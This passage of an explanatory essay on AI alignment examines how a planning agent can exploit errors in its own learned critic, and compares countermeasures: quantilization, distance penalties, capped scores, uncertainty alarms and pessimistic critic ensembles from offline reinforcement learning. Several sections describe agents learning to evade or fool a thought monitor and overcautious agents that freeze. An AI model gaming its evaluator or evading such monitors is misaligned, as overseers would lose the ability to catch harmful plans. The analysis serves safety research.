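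The guarantee also weakens when an agent quantilizes one step at a time. Suppose a harmful plan takes five unusual steps, each with a one-in-ten chance under the base distribution. An agent sampling from that distribution would complete the plan once in 100,000 attempts. If the critic scores each of those steps above the alternatives, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 completes it every time. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

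*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, modelled as Markov decision processes (MDPs), and gives a reasonably fast algorithm. But it generalises a method that assumes the harms from separate steps are independent, which means roughly that they add up. A plan whose five steps do harm only in combination would break that assumption, so an agent that has three thoughts a second would do better to quantilize over complete plans than over single thoughts.

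A quantilizer might also build or become an agent that doesn't quantilize. *Embedded Agency* points out that it has no special reason to keep the method when it improves itself or creates new agents. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantilizer will seldom hand a task to a score-maximizing agent if the base distribution makes doing so very unlikely, even though this may be a good way to score highly. This protection would be weak if people routinely delegated work to AI agents.

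### Penalties for moving away from familiar plans

Instead of limiting each choice, designers could discourage the generator from moving far from an earlier version of itself. Write π₀(t) for the earlier version's probability of producing thought t, and π(t) for the current one's. A common penalty is

β Σ π(t) log(π(t)/π₀(t))

where β sets how much the distance matters. The generator that gets the best average score after paying this penalty produces thoughts in proportion to

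π₀(t) exp(V(t)/β)

This is ThermodynamicBot's formula, adjusted for how likely the old generator was to produce each thought. The old generator rarely produced exploits, but a high enough score can overcome any degree of rarity. In the running example with β = 1, exploits would make up about 10 per cent of the generator's thoughts if they scored 8, and about 86 per cent if they scored 12.

A fixed limit on the distance doesn't have this weakness, because a higher score doesn't permit a larger change. But the distance is an average over all thoughts, so the generator can make a rare thought far more common while the distance stays small. A limit of 0.1, for example, lets exploits rise from 0.01 per cent of thoughts to about 2.3 per cent, more than 200 times as many.

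Carey proves that an agent can do arbitrarily badly if it ever takes an action absent from the demonstrations. In a continuous space, such as the possible positions of a robot's joints, nearly every exact action is absent. An agent that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to the demonstrations therefore has no guarantee against arbitrarily bad outcomes. When Carey wrote, all the published methods he knew of for combining optimization and imitation used such a weighted sum.

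These are worst cases, and penalties can work well on the errors agents have in practice. Rewarding TD-MPC2's actor for staying close to the planner's past actions shrank the critic's overestimates and greatly improved the robots' performance. But simulated robots keep the same joints throughout training, while a brain-like agent keeps learning new concepts. A copy of the generator saved in January couldn't assign a sensible probability to a plan that uses something the agent learned in June. The designers could treat every such plan as strange, but that would stop the agent from using what it had learned. They could instead update the saved copy, but then a series of small permitted changes could take the agent far from the original generator.

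### Changing what the generator learns from

Designers could also train the generator on reward alone and use the critic only to choose among finished plans, so that the generator doesn't learn the critic's mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a main AI system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with the main system's goal, such as a tool that inspects a network for signs that it has learned a goal of its own. A critic used this way would be closer to that tool.

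Blocking the critic's slopes would greatly affect an agent like LeCun's if its designers had used them to train the actor, though the pessimist would expect the agent to learn much more slowly. Byrnes's agent would be unaffected, because its generator already receives only a single number. To protect that agent, designers would have to withhold the number too. The generator would then learn only from outcomes like the taste of the noodles, and would get no feedback on most of its thoughts, because most never lead to such an outcome.

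The pessimist also suggested a less drastic change. When the critic gives a high score to something that people judge to be bad, designers could send negative feedback to the generator as well as the critic. This is meant to reduce the generator's habit of trying odd plans, which survives each correction to the critic. The pessimist expected the feedback to be terrible for exploration, because an agent punished for odd plans that fail will try fewer odd plans, including ones that would have worked.

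People would have to punish the generator only for plans that turn out badly, not for plans that merely fall short of their scores. In the noisy-critic example, the highest-scoring of 100 plans scored 3.55 but was worth 1.77, which was still very good. If every overestimate were punished, the generator would learn to avoid its best plans. This approach requires someone who can tell bad plans from disappointing ones, and it can't help if the first mistake is a disaster.

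The pessimist also doubted that a generator's learned avoidance would extend to new exploits any better than the critic's corrections do. Suppose there are 1,000 ways of reaching an exploit and training blocks 995 of them. The pessimist thought a good optimizer would still be looking for the remaining five. That is fair, but if the routes were equally likely, p would have fallen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million. An agent comparing 10,000 plans would then pick an exploit 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 63 per cent. An agent comparing 1.4 million plans would still pick one about half the time.

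### Whether a restricted planner would lose

All of these measures involve a tradeoff that a developer in a race might refuse to make. A commenter on one of Turner's essays argued that an AI that doesn't search for the highest-scored plan will lose to one that does, if they start with equal abilities and resources. The commenter hoped that making an AI safe wouldn't require giving up that search.

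Turner thinks an agent does better to close off large parts of the search and decide what is worth thinking about than to search every possible plan. An agent that searched every plan would have to consider the ideas most dangerous to itself, such as arguments perfectly designed to take over its mind, and would need a critic strong enough to resist them all. It would therefore spend effort both attacking its own judgement and defending it. In most of his own planning, Turner considers at most three plans and spends most of his effort coming up with them.

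The commenter replied that such an agent still looks for the highest-scoring plan among those it hasn't closed off. People who plan in Turner's way still get scammed and join cults, and some arrive at crazy ideologies by honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner pointed out that in most of these cases someone else was working to deceive them, but he said the example of religion had made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed. The commenter then argued that an AI as capable as a whole human society might have to search as much as that society does, and that people collectively come across dangerous ideas quite often.

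The pessimist on LessWrong disputed the claim that wide search is wasteful. For some simple kinds of world-model, known algorithms can sample futures as ThermodynamicBot does, without listing them one by one. They give the same result as an exhaustive search with far less computation, so an agent wouldn't save much by skipping the dangerous plans. But nobody has shown that these algorithms can handle a world-model as rich as a person's. The pessimist also saw no reason to expect that the plans an agent skips to save time would be the dangerous ones.

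Real developers would be choosing between searching, say, 100 plans and 10,000, so neither side needs exhaustive search to make its case. With the noisy critic and no exploits, the wider search raises the mean worth of the chosen plan from 1.77 to 2.72. If exploits are worth −10, the wider search still does better as long as fewer than about 1 plan in 130,000 is an exploit, but it does far worse if 1 in 10,000 is.

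That comparison assumes that exploits hurt the agent that falls for them, but some would hurt only other people. A company whose AGI made Liemonds for a hundredth of the cost of diamonds might do very well until its customers found out. In that case, competition would favour the worse planner during that time.

Even when exploits hurt the agent, its developers may be slow to notice. If 1 plan in 10,000 is an exploit, an agent that compares 1,000 plans does worse on average than one that compares 100. But about nine times in ten it avoids the exploits and gets a plan worth about 2.29, while the agent that compares 100 usually gets one worth about 1.77. Until the first bad failure, the developer whose agent compares more plans would appear to have the better product.

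## Making the critic doubt its own scores

A developer who won't accept a narrower search could try to lower exploits' scores. An exploit that scores 12 beats every sound plan in the earlier examples, but it would seldom win with a score of 2.

### Several scores instead of one

In Byrnes's model, an AGI's designers could choose what the other thought assessors predict. For safety, he suggests that some predict whether a plan involves being helpful, deceiving anyone or getting someone hurt. Others would cover the task, for example by predicting whether a plan will lead to a better solar panel. He would also add perhaps 30,000 that don't affect decisions, one for each word in the dictionary, so that engineers could see roughly what the agent is thinking about.

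He says that adding up the scores is probably a bad way to combine them, because one astronomical score could make up for a disastrous one. He would use a function with strongly diminishing returns, minimum acceptable scores, or both. Say an agent is choosing between two coatings for solar panels. One is a modest improvement. The other would do little for the panels and poison people near the factory, but the task assessor badly overrates it.

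| Plan | Honest | Hurts nobody | Follows norms | Better panel | Plain sum | Sum with scores capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest coating | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 28 | 28 |
| Poisonous coating | 6 | −4 | 5 | 60 | 67 | 17 |

The plain sum picks the poisonous coating. A rule that rejects any plan with a safety score below 0 leaves only the modest coating, however high the poisonous one's task score is. The cap also picks the modest coating, but both rules depend on a safety assessor noticing the poison. If the poisonous coating had wrongly scored 8 on "hurts nobody", it would have met the safety minimum and won under the cap with a total of 29.

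Capping scores can help even when there is only one critic. In the noisy-critic example, 1 plan in 10,000 was an exploit, and an agent that compared 10,000 plans chose one worth −5.3 on average. If every score above 3 counts as 3, about 170 of the 10,000 plans tie for the top, and on average one of them is an exploit. An agent that picks among them at random gets a plan worth about 1.7 on average, and searching more plans does no further harm. The cap in effect makes the agent a quantilizer with q of about 0.017.

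Turner doubts that bounded scores are enough, because he expects many bad plans to get the top score too. He would be right about an agent whose generator had drifted. If p had risen to 1 in 100, about 37 per cent of the plans tied for the top score would be exploits. But the cap would also slow the drift. In the earlier calculation, a prediction error of 10 multiplied p by 2.7 each time, while an error of 3 would multiply it by only 1.35.

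Each assessor needs a training signal, and Byrnes suggests showing the AGI videos that people have labelled. But a label on a video of Alice deceiving Bob might teach the AGI to dislike deception by anyone, when its designers wanted it to dislike deceiving people itself. Byrnes would want to shut down an AGI set on stopping other people's deceptions. The designers could instead label the AGI's own actions, but some of those actions might be dangerous, and people can label only the lies they catch.

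### Four signs of an unfamiliar thought

Minimum scores don't help when all the assessors are guessing. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could monitor an AGI's thoughts and detect when its learned preferences no longer apply. He lists four signs the program could look for.

One way an assessor can indicate that a score is uncertain is to output a wide range around it. For example, it might give dinner at the noodle shop a 4, plus or minus 0.5, and uploading a friend a 4, plus or minus 5.

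Another sign that a score may be unreliable is that the assessors disagree in a new way. In most of the agent's experience, plans that hurt nobody have also followed ordinary norms. If a plan scores 8 for hurting nobody and −6 for following norms, it is unlike the cases that trained those assessors.

The agent may also seem torn. The critic's score might be 8 when the agent thinks about how Liemonds sparkle and −4 when it thinks about customers finding out. If γ is 1 and no reward arrives, the prediction error alternates between −12 and +12 as the agent's attention moves back and forth.

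The last sign is that the world-model is in a very improbable state. This happens when someone opens the fridge and finds a lit candle inside, because even the best explanation they can think of is unlikely.

Existing systems offer some support for two of these signs. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained ten critics on recordings of a simulated robot. Throughout training, the critics disagreed more about random actions than about actions like those in the recordings. In the Wall task, a planner did much better when it marked down plans on which two learned networks disagreed.

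The signs should work best on isolated blind spots. A string of nonsense with an enormous score would probably produce a wide range and an improbable world-model state. But the woman's critic was confidently wrong about the noodle shop, and having dinner there was an ordinary idea. Good new ideas would also show these signs. The first plan to grow diamonds in a laboratory would have looked very odd to an agent that had only ever bought them.

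### What the agent does when the alarm goes off

The simplest response is conservatism. The program makes the thought's valence negative, so the agent drops it and tries another. An agent with this rule might reject every plan and do nothing. Byrnes doesn't think that is dangerous in itself, unless the AGI is in charge of something that needs urgent action, such as a burning aeroplane. An AGI that sometimes froze could still help to design safer AGIs. He worries more that if it always froze, developers would turn the conservatism down until it did something useful, and it's unclear whether the remaining caution would be enough.

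Suppose the program gives each plan a strangeness rating. Ordinary plans average 0, useful new ideas average 2, and exploits average 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The agent rejects every plan rated above a cut-off. As before, 1 plan in 10,000 is an exploit, and any exploit that gets through outscores everything else.

| Cut-off | Ordinary plans allowed | New ideas allowed | Exploits allowed | Chance of picking an exploit from 10,000 plans |
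|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 16% | 15% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 84% | 50% | 39% |

With the cut-off at 1, the agent is fairly safe but rejects five in six of the new ideas its developers built it to find. With the cut-off at 3, it accepts most of them, but the alarm only reduces the risk from 63 to 39 per cent. The developers would need an alarm that better separates exploits from new ideas.

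The agent could instead work out how its concepts apply to the new case. This is the concept extrapolation problem, which also arises with a frozen critic, and Byrnes knows of no good solution. For example, an agent that values human flourishing would have no obvious signal for judging whether people with computers joined to their brains are flourishing.

When the critic is unsure of a score, people could supply it. In one version, the monitoring program shuts the AGI down and prints out its neural activity, and programmers work out what it was thinking and set the valence by hand. Byrnes considers this unrealistic, mainly because people can't interpret networks that well. When an image classifier is unsure about a picture, engineers can look at the picture, but they may have no way to look at an AGI's thought.

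In another version, the AGI wants to ask its supervisor and uses all its intelligence to make the question clear. But the safeguard is then one of the AGI's own learned desires, which will also have to guide it in unfamiliar cases, such as when the supervisor is drunk or the AGI could ask a leading question. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has argued that a helpful agent would keep correcting its own preferences in the direction people would like. Byrnes is inclined to doubt this, because the agent's idea of what people want could itself drift.

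Alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested to Byrnes that an AGI could model how people would extend their values to a new concept. Wentworth expects people to be able to understand an AGI's new concepts, just as someone who grew up in a desert can understand snow once they see it. Byrnes replied that he would judge a new concept, such as uploaded people, by consulting his own reactions. An AGI would need something like human innate drives to do the same, and he thinks anyone who could build such an AGI would arguably have solved the safety problem already.

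### Taking the lowest of many scores

Reinforcement learning researchers have tested conservatism on agents that learn only from a fixed record of experience, where no new reward corrects an inflated score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from each score, with a larger penalty where the record has less data.

One way to do this is to train N critics on the same record, starting from different random weights, and use the lowest score. If the critics' scores for a plan follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average

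m − c(N)σ

where c(N) is about 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten and 3.04 for 500. *UNIQ* (2026) gives its approximate growth as √(2 log N), so each extra critic adds less caution than the one before. Taking the lowest score puts the optimizer's curse into reverse.

An earlier example compared a familiar plan that scored 3, with σ = 0.5, and a strange plan that scored 6, with σ = 3. With two critics, the lowest score averages 2.7 for the familiar plan and 4.3 for the strange one, so the strange plan still wins. With ten critics, the averages fall to 2.2 and 1.4, and the familiar plan wins.

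An and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings of simulated robots. On its scale, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Over 18 sets of recordings, an agent using the lower of two critics' scores averaged 16.2, well below the 49.9 achieved by copying the recorded behaviour. With more critics, the same agent averaged 84.5.

An and colleagues found that the method needed 200 to 500 critics for a hopping robot because the critics' slopes were too similar. Take the critic that scored a diamond at 5 times its hardness plus 3 times its blueness. If a second critic multiplies blueness by 2.9, both give very blue diamonds very high scores, and taking the lower one hardly helps. With a multiplier of −2 instead, the lower score falls as the diamond gets bluer. An and colleagues therefore trained the critics to have different slopes. The hopping tasks then needed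 fewer than 50 critics, and the average over all 18 sets was 85.2. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also credits such diversity with better estimates of uncertainty.

Both versions did worse on recordings of people controlling a robot hand with 24 joints. On a pen-positioning task, the version that takes the lowest score got 9.5, copying got 25.8, and the version with varied slopes got 52.1. Neither version scored above 11 on the other three tasks. An and colleagues suggest that the pen recordings, at 5,000 steps, may have been too short. The number of joints may also matter, since more joints give the critics more directions in which to share a mistake.

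### Training a critic to be pessimistic

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the caution into the critic's training. Along with the usual correction of errors, their rule lowers the scores of actions that the agent favours and raises the scores of actions in the record. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that the recorded data anchor familiar scores, so the penalty mostly lowers unfamiliar ones. If the agent has only a single choice to make, the critic's score for action a settles at

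V(a) = R₀(a) − α(π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)

Here R₀(a) is what the critic would have learned from the record alone, π(a) is how often the agent now proposes the action, π₀(a) is how often the action appears in the record, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If exploits make up 1 in 10,000 recorded plans but 1 in 100 of the plans the agent now proposes, π(a)/π₀(a) is 100. With α at 0.1, each exploit loses 0.1 × (100 − 1) = 9.9 points. This would suit a brain-like agent well, because the penalty grows as the generator drifts from the record. But it also penalises the generator for learning to propose good plans more often.

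Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the critic's average score for the agent's own choices is very unlikely to exceed their true average value. Individual scores can still be too high, and the proofs cover only simple critics and some neural networks. Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted and actual reward for a hopping robot that had learned from mediocre recordings.

| Critic | Predicted reward minus actual reward |
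|---|---|
| Lowest of 2 critics | 26 trillion |
| Lowest of 10 critics | 1.1 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 critics | 885,000 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | −7 |
| Same, without raising recorded scores | −157 |

The huge overestimates built up because the critics were learning from their own scores for later steps. But the critic with the smallest error didn't produce the best behaviour. When An and colleagues used recordings of this type, an agent trained with Conservative Q-Learning scored 61.9, while one trained on the lowest score from 500 critics scored 100.3. The agents trained with ensembles also chose from a wider range of actions. An ensemble can allow an unfamiliar action if all its critics score it highly, but Conservative Q-Learning lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions in general.

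Pessimism often has this drawback. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic agent avoids whatever its data barely cover, even if the true value there is high. Poor data make this worse. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested Conservative Q-Learning on recordings of two simulated robots that mixed expert and random behaviour, and the method did worse as the random share rose. But pessimism can be more selective. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) looks near the agent's usual actions for ones that score well even on a cautious estimate, and uses those during training. It reports that this improved other methods.

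### How much caution to keep

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether agents need such penalties at all. They describe a choice that amounts to picking between two slot machines. In the recorded data, one machine pays out half the time, and the other was never played. With a large enough penalty, an agent always plays the familiar machine. Their agent tries the other one and then keeps to whichever seems better. Suppose it needs 10 plays out of 100 to find out which is better. Compared with always playing the familiar machine, it loses about 4 payouts if the unfamiliar machine pays 10 per cent of the time, and gains about 40 if that machine pays 90 per cent of the time.

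This is a good argument if the agent can recover from its mistakes, but the agent shouldn't try an unfamiliar option even once if it might delete a company's only backups.

Their agent, NEUBAY, also uses uncertainty, but to decide when to stop simulating a sequence of events. It learns 100 world-models and stops when their predictions differ more than they ever do on the recorded data. On 12 sets of D4RL recordings, it averaged 80.1, compared with 61.6 for Conservative Q-Learning, 76.0 for the critics with varied slopes, and 83.6 for the best conservative method. NEUBAY fell much further behind on some harder tasks, such as guiding a four-legged robot through a maze, where it averaged 28.8 and the best other model-based method averaged 64.9.

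Ni and colleagues then tried penalising NEUBAY's imagined rewards wherever its world-models disagreed.

| Strength of penalty | Average score on the 12 sets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 |
| 1 | 73.1 |
| 5 | 57.4 |

Based on these averages, a developer would have no reason to keep a small penalty and a good reason to remove a large one, which is what Byrnes fears. Yet on one set of recordings of the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, so the right amount of caution varies by task. Researchers in this field commonly choose such settings by running the trained agent in the real environment and keeping whatever works best, as Ni and colleagues did for two of NEUBAY's other settings. An AGI's developers couldn't safely do this if the plans they feared would cause irreversible harm.

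### Blind spots in the detector

A doubt detector can be wrong, as can the estimate of σ in the Bayesian correction. Turner expects a wide enough search to find bad plans that the detector misses, because building a detector that catches every bad plan is equivalent to specifying the right values for every possible plan.

Experiments with language models partly support him. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that a combination of several reward models was harder to exploit than a single one, especially when its members had differed from the start of training and not just in the final stage. But the language model could still exploit the combination in some ways, because all the members made similar errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later attempts to make the members more varied, for example by giving them different specialities.

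Adding critics stops helping once the only errors left are the ones they all share. Suppose 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful, a tenth of the harmful plans fool every critic, and each of the rest has an even chance of fooling any one critic, independently of the others. A single critic misses 55 per cent of the harmful plans, five critics together miss 13 per cent, and ten miss 10 per cent, as would a thousand. If the harmful plans that get through score higher than all other plans, an agent with ten critics has about a 10 per cent chance of picking one when it compares 10,000 plans, and a 64 per cent chance when it compares 100,000.

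So an ensemble may allow a much wider search, though it can't make an unlimited one safe. The robot experiments suggest the benefit can be large. An and colleagues trained their actor to follow the slopes of the lowest score any critic gave. The pessimist on LessWrong expected this kind of training to teach an actor its critic's weaknesses, but adding critics of the same type, trained on the same recordings, was enough to raise the robots' average score from 16.2 to 84.5.

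Byrnes's assessors might share fewer errors than copies of one critic would, because they predict different things. But they all take their input from the same thought generator. If the agent's concept of a diamond also covers Liemonds, every assessor responds to a plan for Liemonds as it would to a plan for diamonds. Their ranges could then be narrow and their scores could agree, so the alarm would not go off.

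Designers could also try to harden the detector against misleading inputs, but experience with image classifiers isn't encouraging. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that one of the best defences in 2022 guaranteed 77.8 per cent accuracy against tiny changes to a picture, but only 54.6 per cent against changes three times as large, which people still couldn't see. The defended classifier was also less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 84 per cent compared with 91 per cent for the best undefended one. A detector that lost accuracy on ordinary inputs in the same way would raise more false alarms, giving its developers more reason to make it less sensitive.

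Forcing the valence negative causes another problem, because valence also trains the generator. The generator would learn to avoid thoughts that set off the alarm, but valence would still reinforce the exploits the alarm missed. In the earlier calculation, p rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 per cent in about an hour and a half. If the alarm caught nine exploits in ten, and the generator could learn what the missed ones had in common, p would reach the same level in about 15 hours.

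The alarm could instead pause the agent and alert an engineer, without affecting what the generator learns. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that there is still some pressure on a system to fool such a tool if developers use it to decide when to abort a training run or change its settings. Engineers who keep adjusting an AGI until the alarm stops might remove its exploits or end up with an AGI whose exploits the alarm can't detect.
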